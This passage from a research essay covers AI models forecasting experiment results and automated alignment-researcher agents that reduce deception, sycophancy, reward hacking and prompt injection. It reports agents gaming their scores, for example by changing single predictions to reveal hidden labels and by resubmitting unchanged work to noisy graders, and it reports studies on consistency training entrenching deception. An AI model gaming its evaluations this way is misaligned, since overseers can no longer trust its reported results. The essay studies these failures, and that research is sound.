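The practical gain was smaller than these correlations suggest. Wang and colleagues repeatedly had the model choose three of 16 candidate changes and measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best of the 16. On OLMo3-100M, the average shortfall was 0.0132 bits per byte of text (a measure of prediction error) for random choices, 0.0028 for the model without records and 0.0007 with them. Records cut the shortfall by three-quarters, but that reduction of 0.0021 is less than half the typical variation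 between repeated runs of the unchanged starting program (0.0054). Still, 16 forecasts cost about $6, compared with about $127 for a typical experiment, so even a modest improvement may be worth paying for.

### Knowing which forecasts to trust

Wang and colleagues asked for a single number with no range, so their study doesn't show whether the model can predict when it is likely to be wrong. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) did ask about confidence. It gave 15 models 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%.

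The experts' accuracy rose with how predictable they thought an outcome was, from about 5% when they thought it was impossible to predict without the experiment to about 80% when they thought it was very predictable. The models' accuracy was about 20% regardless of their stated confidence or predictability ratings. A laboratory that uses such a model therefore can't just act on its confident forecasts and run experiments only for the rest.

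Background facts chosen by experts, mostly from earlier studies, raised the models' accuracy by only about 3 percentage points on average. Measured results may be more useful than background facts. Wang and colleagues supplied results from dozens or hundreds of experiments on the same system, and whole papers helped GPT-4.1 but abstracts did not. The tasks also differ in difficulty, because ranking changes to a training program is easier than stating the outcome of a new chemistry experiment.

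When the models wrote their own background instead, their forecasts were usually less accurate than with no background. In Green and Armstrong's study, people made better forecasts when asked to list similar conflicts, but Sehwag and colleagues' result suggests that asking a model to recall relevant facts is a poor substitute for giving it a written record.

### The same environment or a neighboring one

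Wang and colleagues tested whether records carry over between five environments, each of which trained a small language model. They forecast results in one environment using 244 records from the other four. The average correlation rose from 0.63 without records to 0.73 with them. The improvement was statistically clear in three of the five environments.

They also compared the two kinds of record directly, in a simulated research project on OLMo3-100M. In each of eight rounds, 16 new candidates arrived and the model chose three to test. The best gain it found was 15.8% higher with 244 records from the same environment than with no initial records, and 11.6% higher with 244 records from four other environments.

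This is the closest any of these studies comes to varying how similar the past cases are. The nearer cases did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance, because it comes from five simulations that drew on the same 231 candidates. The model also saw the results of its own choices after each round, and by the last round it had 21 records from the same environment in every condition, which would have narrowed the gap.

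The records from other environments were still near cases, because all of them came from training small language models on text, though with different designs and settings. None of these studies gave a grader results from a distant field, or unrelated results as a control. Researchers have compared providing related work with providing none, but they have not compared near cases with far ones.

The nearest-neighbor program shows how a near case can mislead. With records from other environments, its average correlation was 0.36, compared with 0.63 for Claude without any records. One proposal involved Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in other environments, so the program predicted a gain of 0.018. But the target environment, Nanochat, already used Muon, and the change made the result worse by 0.036. Without any records, Claude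 had predicted that the change would make it worse by 0.035.

The nearest-neighbor program matched the proposal to past cases with similar wording, but the changes in those cases replaced something different. In Gentner's terms, it matched the objects but not the relation. Claude ranked Nanochat's candidates better with records from other environments (0.71) than without them (0.57), while the program scored −0.17 with the same records. Near cases seem safest with a grader that can work out why each result happened.

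Other systems use near cases without testing how near they should be. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), a model compared proposed programs after reading earlier programs from the same search, along with their scores. The researchers added the earlier programs starting with those closest to the new proposals' parent, and accuracy rose as they added more. Each addition was at least as distant as the last, so somewhat more distant programs apparently still helped.

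The system in Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues' *AIM* (2026) groups ideas by topic and uses the scores of tested ideas to rank their untested neighbors. It also checks whether the code carried out the idea and, if not, rewrites the idea's description to match the code. Any laboratory that records past cases would benefit from the same check, because a result filed under the wrong idea would distort later forecasts.

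### Leaked answers and easy pairs

A model can appear to forecast a result that it has already read. Wen and colleagues guarded against this by using test papers published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. They also tested the system on 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas from Si and colleagues' execution study, and it was right on 63.6% of them. With so few pairs, the true rate could be from about 47% to 78%, so the system may have been guessing. Wang and colleagues ran all the experiments themselves to avoid testing models on results they had already read.

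The main test by Mule and colleagues used older papers, which Qwen3-8B may have been trained on. Before fine-tuning, however, the model evidently couldn't recall the answers. It scored 20% to 25%, no better than the 25% expected from guessing. Guessing scores 25% because an answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right winner both before and after the two ideas were swapped.

Retrieval can also leak the answer, because a search may find the paper that reports it. Sehwag and colleagues turned off web search for this reason. *Proof of Time*, a benchmark for forecasting scientific outcomes, gives models an offline collection of evidence frozen before a cutoff date. In the study by Wen and colleagues, o3 used the same search and did no better than guessing, which suggests that the retrieved papers rarely revealed the answer.

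Selected material can leak results more subtly. The experts who chose the background facts for *SciPredict* had read the results, so even the 3-point gain may partly reflect hints. Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the tested changes from the records when forecasting across environments, but they don't describe doing so when forecasting within one. Some of the benefit of near cases within an environment may come from records of changes almost identical to the one being tested.

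A grader could also do well on some pairs by using a shortcut, such as choosing the more complicated idea if complicated ideas usually win. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest possible shortcuts and tested 289 of them. On average, their system was right 81.3% of the time when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't. Shortcuts probably explain part of the system's success, but not most of it.

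### From a pair to the best of a hundred

A laboratory choosing from a large pool needs to know more than how often a grader picks the better of two ideas. If the grader's scores and the true quality are jointly normal, as in the earlier selection formula, the chance of ranking a random pair correctly is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

so ρ = sin(π(P − 1/2)). The table converts three of Wen and colleagues' results into a grader accuracy and then into the expected quality of the idea that grader would choose from 100.

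| Accuracy on pairs | Grader accuracy, ρ | Chosen idea, in standard deviations above the mean | Share of ideas that are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% (GPT-4.1 with whole papers) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 41% |
| 64.4% (full system, language processing) | 0.44 | 1.10 | 14% |
| 77% (full system, all pairs) | 0.75 | 1.88 | 3% |
| 100% | 1 | 2.51 | 0.6% |

A grader that is right on 77% of pairs would therefore usually choose a very good idea, though probably not the best one. In the earlier invented example, far sources were the better choice among 100 ideas if ρ was above about 0.40, which corresponds to being right on 63% of pairs. The system's accuracy on language-processing ideas is barely above that.

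The conversion is too generous if the test leaves out close pairs. The chance of ranking two ideas correctly when their true quality differs by d standard deviations is

Φ(ρd / √(2(1 − ρ²)))

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a value. With ρ = 0.6, this is 70% for ideas one standard deviation apart and 86% for ideas two apart. The version of Mule and colleagues' model that scored 77% overall was right on 71% and 86% of such pairs, so it performed like a grader with an accuracy of about 0.6. Such a grader would get only about 70% of random pairs right. This may be a little harsh, because the scoring treated every answer that changed with the order as wrong.

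A good overall ranking can also miss the best candidates. When the goal was to make a model generate text faster, Claude with records ranked the changes much better than the nearest-neighbor program did (a correlation of 0.88 compared with 0.62). But the best change in the program's top three was on average 1.6 tokens per second short of the best of all 16, compared with 2.5 for Claude's top three. Errors among the weak candidates lower the correlation, even though only errors at the top can make the laboratory miss the best idea.

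Foster and colleagues tested experiment selection on 20 machine learning tasks. At each step of a search, Qwen3.6-27B wrote 15 candidate programs and picked one to run. A final score of 1 means the search matched the best published result.

| How the system picked | Final score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reading the candidates and past results | 0.711 |
| By also running short pilot experiments | 0.729 |
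| By running all 15 and keeping the best | 0.748 |

Choosing candidates by reading alone achieved about 42% of the improvement that running every candidate would have brought, and choosing with pilot experiments achieved about 70%. In a separate test on pairs, three stronger models that only read the candidates were right 65% to 67% of the time, while GPT-5 with five-minute pilots was right 79% of the time. A short trial therefore seems to give a grader much more information than past cases alone. This helps with outcome-gradable problems, but on a hard-to-supervise problem someone would still have to judge whether the trial succeeded.

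## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

A laboratory has less need to predict a proposal's result if it can test the proposal in half an hour. Anthropic published two studies, in April and August 2026, in which AARs proposed methods for outcome-gradable alignment problems, tested them and built on what worked. Both studies varied the agents' starting points, so they provide evidence on whether variety improves proposals. But neither varied analogical distance by giving some teams of agents sources from near fields and others sources from distant ones.

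### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the weak-to-strong problem described earlier. The agents looked for ways to train a stronger model (the student) on error-filled labels from a weaker one (the teacher) so that the student outperformed the teacher. Both were small open models, the teacher with about 0.5 billion parameters and the student with about 4 billion, and their main task was to pick the better of two chat replies. The setup imitates people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

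The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 64.6% of the time has a PGR of 0.23, and one that is right 79.4% of the time has a PGR of 0.97.

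The accuracies in this example are invented, but the two PGRs are the study's main results. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so partly fitted their methods to the test. Some also cheated, for example by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers disqualified the cheating entries they detected. They also tried the best method on two kinds of data not used to develop it. It scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding,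 and even the coding score was about twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, but at production scale it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that they didn't get a clear enough signal from the larger model, since they tried only one way of asking for its preferences. Whatever the reason, the result shows that even near cases can mislead, because the method's earlier success on the same kind of problem would have been a poor predictor of its result at production scale.

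### Different starting directions

Wen and colleagues gave each of nine parallel agents a short, vague direction so that they would not all pursue the same idea. One direction was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to give some training examples more weight than others. A third, quoted in *Import AI 454* (Clark, 2026), was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which draws out what a model knows without using labels. A second team of nine agents received no directions.

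The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. The other team still reached almost three times the human PGR, but its agents soon settled on similar ideas.

To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the ideas into 11 families, such as self-training (in which the student learns from its own predictions) and data filtering. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families:

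H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of ideas in family i, and the result is in bits. If eight ideas all belong to one family, the entropy is 0. If they are spread evenly over four families, it is 2 bits. If four ideas belong to one family, two to another and one to each of two more, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits because one family has half the ideas. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally common families, which is about 3.4 in the last case.

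Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions, as its agents concentrated on self-training and a few other families. It stayed higher in the team with directions.

This comparison has only one team on each side, and the agents in a team read one another's findings, so a single lucky discovery could have improved the whole team's results. The directions may also have helped as hints. Clark points out that people supplied this variety, and people who know the field are likely to suggest directions with some promise. Testing a team with nine directions drawn from a random list of methods would show whether variety alone helps.

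More specific guidance made things worse in preliminary tests, where Claude wrote a large pool of detailed ideas before the agents started. Many of the ideas were again about self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly fixed this. Many also sounded principled but did not work, and agents that had committed to them wasted computing time they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results. This fits the earlier evidence that good research ideas are hard to pick on paper.

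### An "alien" method

The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen and colleagues call most of the resulting methods simple and intuitive, but describe a few as "alien". Their example is Overlap Density, which selects the training examples that the student should learn from. It scores each example on four questions:

- Can a simple classifier predict the teacher's label from the student's embedding of the example?
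- Do the examples with the most similar embeddings have the same label?
- Are there many other examples close by?
- Was the teacher moderately confident, as opposed to nearly certain or undecided?

The method takes a weighted sum of the four scores and keeps the better half of the examples, balanced between the two labels. The student then trains only on these. The PGR was 0.75.

The method probably works because the student already represents much of what makes a reply good, so a label that fits this representation is more likely to be correct. It should work less well if the teacher keeps making the same mistake. If the teacher always preferred longer replies, for instance, the student's embeddings would predict those labels too.

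All the parts of Overlap Density are standard tools in machine learning, so it isn't a far analogy. Some other methods used ideas that originated in other fields. One with a PGR of 0.93 used an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a model and moves it towards the changes that do best. But machine learning researchers have used evolution strategies for a long time, so the agents didn't need to look outside the field to find them.

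### Ten alignment failures and 30 human ideas

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a shared survey of earlier methods and the team's leaderboard, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote a short paper about the one it ranked highest. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could not train on benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

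Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method had closed:

closed = (score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for n benchmarks is the nth root of their product. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%. If a method closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, its overall score is zero. Scoring this way rewards methods that reduce the failure in general and not just on one test.

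A method was also disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, math skills or ability to follow instructions. This check catches only large losses. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

As a baseline, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had published on at least one of the ten. The table uses figures from an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The last column doesn't take into account the capability check, which some of the human ideas failed.

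| Failure | Best AAR method | Human ideas | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 5 | 0% |
| Deception | 82% | 6 | 68% |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 3 | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 7 | 10% |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 | 0% |
| Power seeking | 41% | 1 | 23% |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 4 | 12% |

The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. For all ten failures, their top methods also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen.

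The comparison between people and AI isn't fair, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as a fair contest. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea but couldn't see its results and revise it, while the agents saw the results of roughly 150 methods per failure. Even if both sides' ideas had been equally good on average, the agents' best idea would probably have been better. Under the assumptions of the earlier selection formula, the best of 150 ideas is expected to be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four only about 1.0. The agents' methods were far from independent, but the agents still had many more chances to find a good one.

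Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the human ideas closed 20%. This compares the best method from each run with the average human idea. The difference between the agents' best method (82%) and the best human idea (68%) is much smaller.

Reward hacking is different, because the agents' first valid method beat all five human ideas. But all five had scored zero, which can happen under this scoring rule even if only one benchmark doesn't improve. A researcher who saw that score might have fixed the idea quickly.

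### Human ideas as starting points

Chen and colleagues also ran 30 new teams that each started from one of the human ideas and 30 that chose their own direction. They told the first group to carry out the human idea faithfully, then improve it, and to abandon it only if something else clearly worked better. The two groups did about equally well.

A second experiment on jailbreaks tested whether several different ideas would help more than one. It compared three kinds of team, with seven runs of each. The first received no human idea, the second received one idea shared by all five agents, and the third received a different idea for each agent. Chen and colleagues sorted the proposals into eight families and calculated the entropy over a moving window of 11 methods. With eight families, the maximum is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

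Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits of entropy and those with one shared idea at 1.5, equivalent to about 3.7 and 2.8 equally common families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits. A window in which ten of the 11 methods belong to one family and one to another has an entropy of 0.44 bits, so the agents had almost entirely settled on one approach.

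The extra variety didn't lead to better results. The teams without human ideas had the highest average final score, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These experiments compared different near starting points. The human ideas came from people who had published on the same kinds of failure, and each idea built on earlier alignment papers. Claude models rated the human ideas somewhat more surprising than the agents' typical ideas (42 versus 33 on a scale from 1 to 100). A human idea might have contained a far analogy, but nobody selected the ideas for that.

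The teams in the main study also converged on similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own answers after removing the flattery. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant methods in the literature.

They also found that teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, which they call the exploratory phase. This is weak evidence that exploring caused the gains. Early improvements are usually easier, and average variety fell only slightly over the run, so a loss of variety can't explain much of the slowdown. Across the ten failures, teams that explored more broadly did not do better.

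### Admitting only surprising proposals

Chen and colleagues also tested a filter that applied throughout the search, whereas starting points influence only its beginning. Before an agent could train a model, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web for earlier work and rated how surprising the agent's proposal was, from 1 to 100. Only proposals above 60 went ahead. The instructions defined a score in the 60s or 70s as a combination or component that most researchers wouldn't think to try. Agents could resubmit as often as they liked, but each rejection used up a round.

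| Winning method | Surprise rating | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, no filter | 39 | 23% |
| Sycophancy, with filter | 64 | 34% |
| Power seeking, no filter | 42 | 41% |
| Power seeking, with filter | 66 | 41% |

The filter therefore raised novelty without lowering the benchmark score on either failure. This is encouraging, because rejecting all familiar proposals could easily have left the agents with nothing that worked.

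The results of later audits were more mixed. Chen and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and rates how the tested model responds. On power seeking, the filter's winner was much safer than the ordinary winner in conversations of every length tested. On sycophancy, it was less safe than the ordinary winner and barely safer than the untrained model, so the 11-point gain on the sycophancy benchmarks did not carry over to new situations. Perhaps the more unusual method exploited something specific to those benchmarks, but with only one winner for each type of failure, the difference could also be due to chance.

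The filter is also an imperfect test of whether an idea came from a far source, because it measured whether researchers would have thought of the proposal. An odd combination of two training methods could pass, while an analogy from auditing could fail if somebody had already published it. An experimenter could still easily combine the filter with far sources by giving some agents far sources and others near ones, applying the filter to both groups' proposals, and counting how many pass and how well they do.

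### What the literature review contributed

The clearest near source in the August study was the shared survey. Before each run, four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents searched for earlier work on the failure, its causes and general safety training, and for recent work on adjacent topics. For every method they found, they wrote down the main idea, when it should help, and instructions for repeating it.

Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search with parts of the system removed and compared the best score after 150 methods.

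| Setup | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|
| Everything available | 23.3% |
| No sharing of results between agents | 17.1% |
| Literature review, but no internet | 29.4% |
| Neither literature review nor internet | 20.7% |

With the internet off in both cases, the team without the literature review scored 8.7 points lower than the team with it. This is weak evidence that near sources help with proposing ideas, because each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than the gaps in this table. The team with a review but no internet also did better than the team with everything, which is hard to explain except by chance. If the review does help, it could be by improving how the agents judge ideas, since they also read it before ranking their candidate methods.

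The April study hints that agents should browse such records rather than search them. Agents did best when they had copies of all the team's findings in their own workspace, where they could browse them. They did worse when they had to search a database, because they tended to use keywords, which found only what they already knew to look for. Browsing can turn up useful connections that a search would miss, which may matter more for far sources than for near ones.

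### Why varied starts may have helped only in April

Nobody has tested why different starting points helped in one study and not the other, so the following explanations are conjecture.

The most obvious difference is that variety lasted in April and quickly disappeared in August. A vague direction such as "use interpretability tools" leaves room for many methods, so an agent can keep following it after its first idea fails, while a finished proposal leaves less to try. The August agents could also abandon their starting idea, and the leaderboard showed them which approach was ahead. On this view, the August experiment shows that starting with five specific ideas doesn't keep a team's search varied, but it provides little evidence about whether lasting variety would have helped.

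The problems also differ. On weak-to-strong supervision, several different approaches scored well, including Overlap Density at 0.75 and the evolution strategy at 0.93. A team that settled on self-training early would have missed them. If a single family of methods is best against jailbreaks, converging on it makes sense, because more variety would only waste experiments. On two failures, one of them jailbreaks, the August agents switched to another kind of training when it began to do better, so they weren't simply stuck in their habits.

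The August agents also had a literature survey and used a newer model. Either could have made human guidance less valuable, although the survey could equally have pulled every agent towards the same well-known methods. Finally, the April result may have been luck, since it came from comparing one team with another, while the August jailbreak experiment ran each kind of team seven times.

A better test would give several teams vague directions and require each agent to follow its own direction for, say, 30 methods. If these teams stayed varied but did no better than the others, variety would probably not help much on that problem.

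Rerunning the same system doesn't seem to be a good way to get variety. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes teams of four to six Claude agents working on other research tasks. When the researchers repeated a run on hidden triggers in models, the new team tried strategies equivalent to the first team's. On a writing task, two runs with different Claude models independently chose the same unusual statistic as their main evidence.

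### Measured results chose the winners

Grading matters less in both studies than in most of the research described so far, because methods won on measured results rather than a grader's opinion. The agents decided which of their candidates to test, but they couldn't declare a method successful. The surprise filter used a model's opinion, but only about novelty. These studies therefore provide almost no evidence on whether near cases make graders more accurate.

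But they could supply the material for a test. In the August study, each agent had to finish its short paper before training began, and nobody could change it afterwards. The study produced 1,601 such papers, most of them with a measured result. Researchers could ask a model to predict those results, with and without the results of similar earlier methods, and calculate its accuracy each time. Most of the proposals would draw on near analogies, so the researchers would still need to add some from far sources.

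Measured results also need a good test to be reliable. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, and aimed to improve results on a single benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third.

Even with several benchmarks, the method with the highest score may not be the best. Chen and colleagues audited four methods for reducing deception from different places on the leaderboard, using a scale on which lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. In both cases, the mid-ranked method achieved most or all of the improvement. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, but choosing the top method over a mid-ranked one may improve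 safety less than the benchmark scores suggest.

Scores based on opinion are even easier to exploit. On Arcadia Impact's writing task, a language model scored the agents' drafts. The agents noticed that its scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text, hoping for a lucky one. After about 150 submissions, the content had barely changed. Some of the August agents did much the same with measured scores. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases of cheating, 26 of which were repeated runs of an unchanged method. Only one cheating entry reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was reported as a winner.

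Testing everything will also become harder if experiments take longer. Training runs for the August methods lasted half an hour, but Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days. They suggest training a model to forecast which methods will work, so that the long experiments go to the most promising ones. A laboratory that did this would again depend on the accuracy of its grader.

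## One alignment proposal drawn from a far source and judged by near cases

A small language model may correctly answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, but say "Sydney" if the user hints at Sydney and offers a tip for the answer they want to hear. Anthropic's August study counted this as deception, and the behavior is a good test case for the two-part rule. Chen and colleagues published two proposals for fixing it, the best from a person and the best from an AAR, and other researchers have measured how well similar methods work.

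The proposal below borrows from auditing. It is an invented illustration, and nobody has tested it in this form.

### Proposing a method from auditing

A company that wants to look richer than it is can record a payment it never received. Someone who reads only the company's books may not notice, because the false entry looks like the others. An auditor can therefore ask the bank, which keeps its own record of payments to the company and gains nothing from the false entry. If the payment isn't on the bank statement, something is wrong.

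| Auditing | Language model |
|---|---|
| The payment | The fact |
| The company | A copy of the model under pressure |
| An entry in the company's books | That copy's answer |
| The bank | A second copy, questioned separately without pressure |
| The bank statement | The second copy's answer |
| The auditor | The training program that compares the answers |

The relations that carry over form a connected system. Both records describe the same event, but a motive to misreport affects only one of them. A mismatch is therefore evidence of misreporting, so penalizing mismatches gives the company a reason to keep accurate books.

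These relations suggest a training method:

1. Put the same factual question to two copies of the model in separate conversations, one neutral and one with pressure to give a false answer.
2. Reward both copies if their answers agree.
3. Adjust the model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely, and repeat with many facts and kinds of pressure.

Suppose that each copy gives either the true answer or one particular false answer. If the neutral copy is truthful with probability c and the pressured copy with probability p, they agree with probability

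A = cp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

A model that is truthful 95% of the time when questioned neutrally and 40% of the time under pressure has an A of 0.41. If training raised its truthfulness under pressure to 95%, A would rise to about 0.91, so the reward seems to encourage truthfulness under pressure.

The analogy fails in three ways. A bank has its own evidence about a payment, while two copies of a model share every factual error and bad tendency in its weights. An auditor who finds a mismatch investigates which record is false, but this reward is the same whichever answer is false. A bank doesn't revise its statements to match a customer's books, whereas training also changes the weights that produce the neutral answers.

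The idea is also less original than its far source suggests, because consistency training already exists. It teaches a model to respond the same way to prompts that differ only in irrelevant details. A far source has led to a nearby idea, as when a garage door suggested a cover for a print head. The surprise filter in the August study would probably have rejected the proposal, because Chen and colleagues told the judge to score the core training mechanism and ignore new applications.

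### The closest past results

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two forms of this training. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers a plain question. It then learns to give the same answer to a version of the question with added pressure. Activation consistency training (ACT) compares internal states instead of answers. It minimizes the average of

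‖h(pressured) − h₀(plain)‖²

over the model's layers and the words that both prompts end with. Here h stands for the activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads a prompt, and h₀ for those of the original model before training.

To measure sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues edited multiple-choice questions to include a user's preference for a wrong answer, then recorded how often models avoided that answer. The last two columns convert the results to the August study's measure, the share of the gap to a perfect score.

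| Model | Avoided it before | Avoided it after BCT | Gap closed by BCT | Gap closed by preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 25% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 32% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 31% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 36% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 23% | −93% |

The human proposal in the August study relied heavily on this paper, because both concerned Gemma 2 2B. The figures the proposal cites are accurate. BCT raised the model's resistance from 48.9% to about 62% and barely changed its accuracy on general knowledge, which went from 61.0% to 61.6%. Training on an older model's answers lowered that accuracy to 52.8%.

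But the proposal leaves out a result that counts against its choice of method. Its author avoided preference optimization because it had cut a model's refusal rate from 74% to 33% in another study. On Gemma 2 2B, however, preference optimization closed 45% of the gap, compared with 25% for BCT. It did worse than BCT on the other four models and made Gemini 2.5 Flash much more sycophantic. A grader would have to decide whether the result for the same model matters more than the results for the other four.

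The author also wrote that training a model on its own text "has no comparable known failure mode". But Irpan and colleagues had warned, in the paper that the proposal cites, that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe if it behaves badly on plain prompts.

### A consistent liar passes

The auditing proposal has the same weakness.

| Model | Truthful when neutral | Truthful under pressure | Agreement, A |
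|---|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure | 95% | 40% | 0.41 |
| Honest | 95% | 95% | 0.91 |
| Lies consistently | 5% | 5% | 0.91 |

A model that nearly always lies agrees with itself as often as an honest one, so the reward can't distinguish them.

Training could also push a model towards lying. The slope of A with respect to p is 2c − 1, so greater honesty under pressure raises the reward only if the neutral copy is truthful more than half the time. The slope with respect to c is 2p − 1, so if the pressured copy usually lies, the neutral copy can raise the reward by lying too. For the model in the first row, the slopes are 0.9 and −0.2, so training would mainly make it more honest under pressure, but also slightly less honest without pressure.

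There is experimental evidence that consistency training can strengthen a fault. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave models particular faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Their sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 (it is 6). The table shows how much the frequency of each fault changed after consistency training, in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs.

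| Fault | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misbehavior after narrow training | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on misleading cues in the data | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The increase in sycophancy with BCT is weak evidence, because sycophancy fell in seven of the 20 runs, a split that chance could easily produce. With ACT, it fell in only two.

Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues to the models' starting points. Their models were already sycophantic before the consistency training, so the "clean" answers used as targets were often sycophantic too, and c in the formula was low. The effect also depended on earlier training. Across methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but lowered it by 0.2 points in versions trained to follow instructions. The Gemma model in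 the human proposal was also trained to follow instructions and usually gives the correct capital of Australia, so it is probably closer to the safe case.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens fragile faults and strengthens stable ones. Lying under pressure could be either kind. It looks fragile because it stops when the pressure stops, but giving in to the user can also be a stable habit. Africa and Mani did not test models that strategically hide their aims, but they expect such deception to be a stable fault. If they are right, consistency training could strengthen the kind of deception that worries alignment researchers most.

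They also found that compliance with harmful requests increased in 489 of 494 runs, from an average score of 0.003 to 0.113. A grader who had read this would ask for a jailbreak test after training, which the auditing analogy doesn't suggest.

Two changes would fix much of the proposal. The program could record the neutral answers before training and keep them fixed, as BCT does, which removes the incentive for the neutral copy to lie. It could also keep only facts on which the neutral answers match an outside source. The human proposal included both changes. It sampled about five answers to each of two or three wordings of a science question and kept the question only if nearly all the answers matched the published one. About a quarter of its pressured examples pushed towards the truth, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict every user. The AAR's method used pairs of examples that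 were identical except for whether the statement in them was true.

The far source could also have revealed the main flaw. A bank statement is useful because it is independent of the company's books, and listing where the analogy breaks down is enough to show that the two copies are not independent. This counts against the claim that proposing and judging need different material. But only the near cases could show how large the effect was, which models it affected, and what else the training damaged.

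### A forecast beside the measured results

With these changes, the auditing proposal is essentially BCT. The five BCT results average 30%, so a simple reference-class forecast is that the proposal would close about 30% of the gap.

Another experiment by Irpan and colleagues suggests that further improvement is possible. They copied Gemma 2 2B's activations from a plain prompt into the model as it read the pressured version. The model then resisted the wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%, which closes about 73% of the gap. The method is impractical because it needs a plain version of every prompt, but the result suggests that the model often has the right answer available and that the pressure diverts it from giving that answer.

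The results of similar methods were public before this forecast, so comparing the forecast with them is an illustration and not a fair test. In the August study, the best human idea for deception, presumably the printed proposal, closed 68% of the gap. The AAR's method closed 82%. Both trained the model on its own neutral answers, so the forecast was far too low for the two methods most like the proposal. It would have been too high for a typical human idea, however. Anthropic gives an average of 20% for the six human ideas, so the other five averaged about 10%.

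Selection explains part of the shortfall, because the two methods were the best of six and the best of more than 150. The methods also had useful additions. The human proposal, for example, generated its target answers under a short instruction to be honest. In an earlier study it cites, such instructions alone had raised honesty under pressure by 9 to 12 points. The five BCT results came from one paper and one kind of test, so their narrow range, from 23% to 36%, greatly understated the uncertainty.

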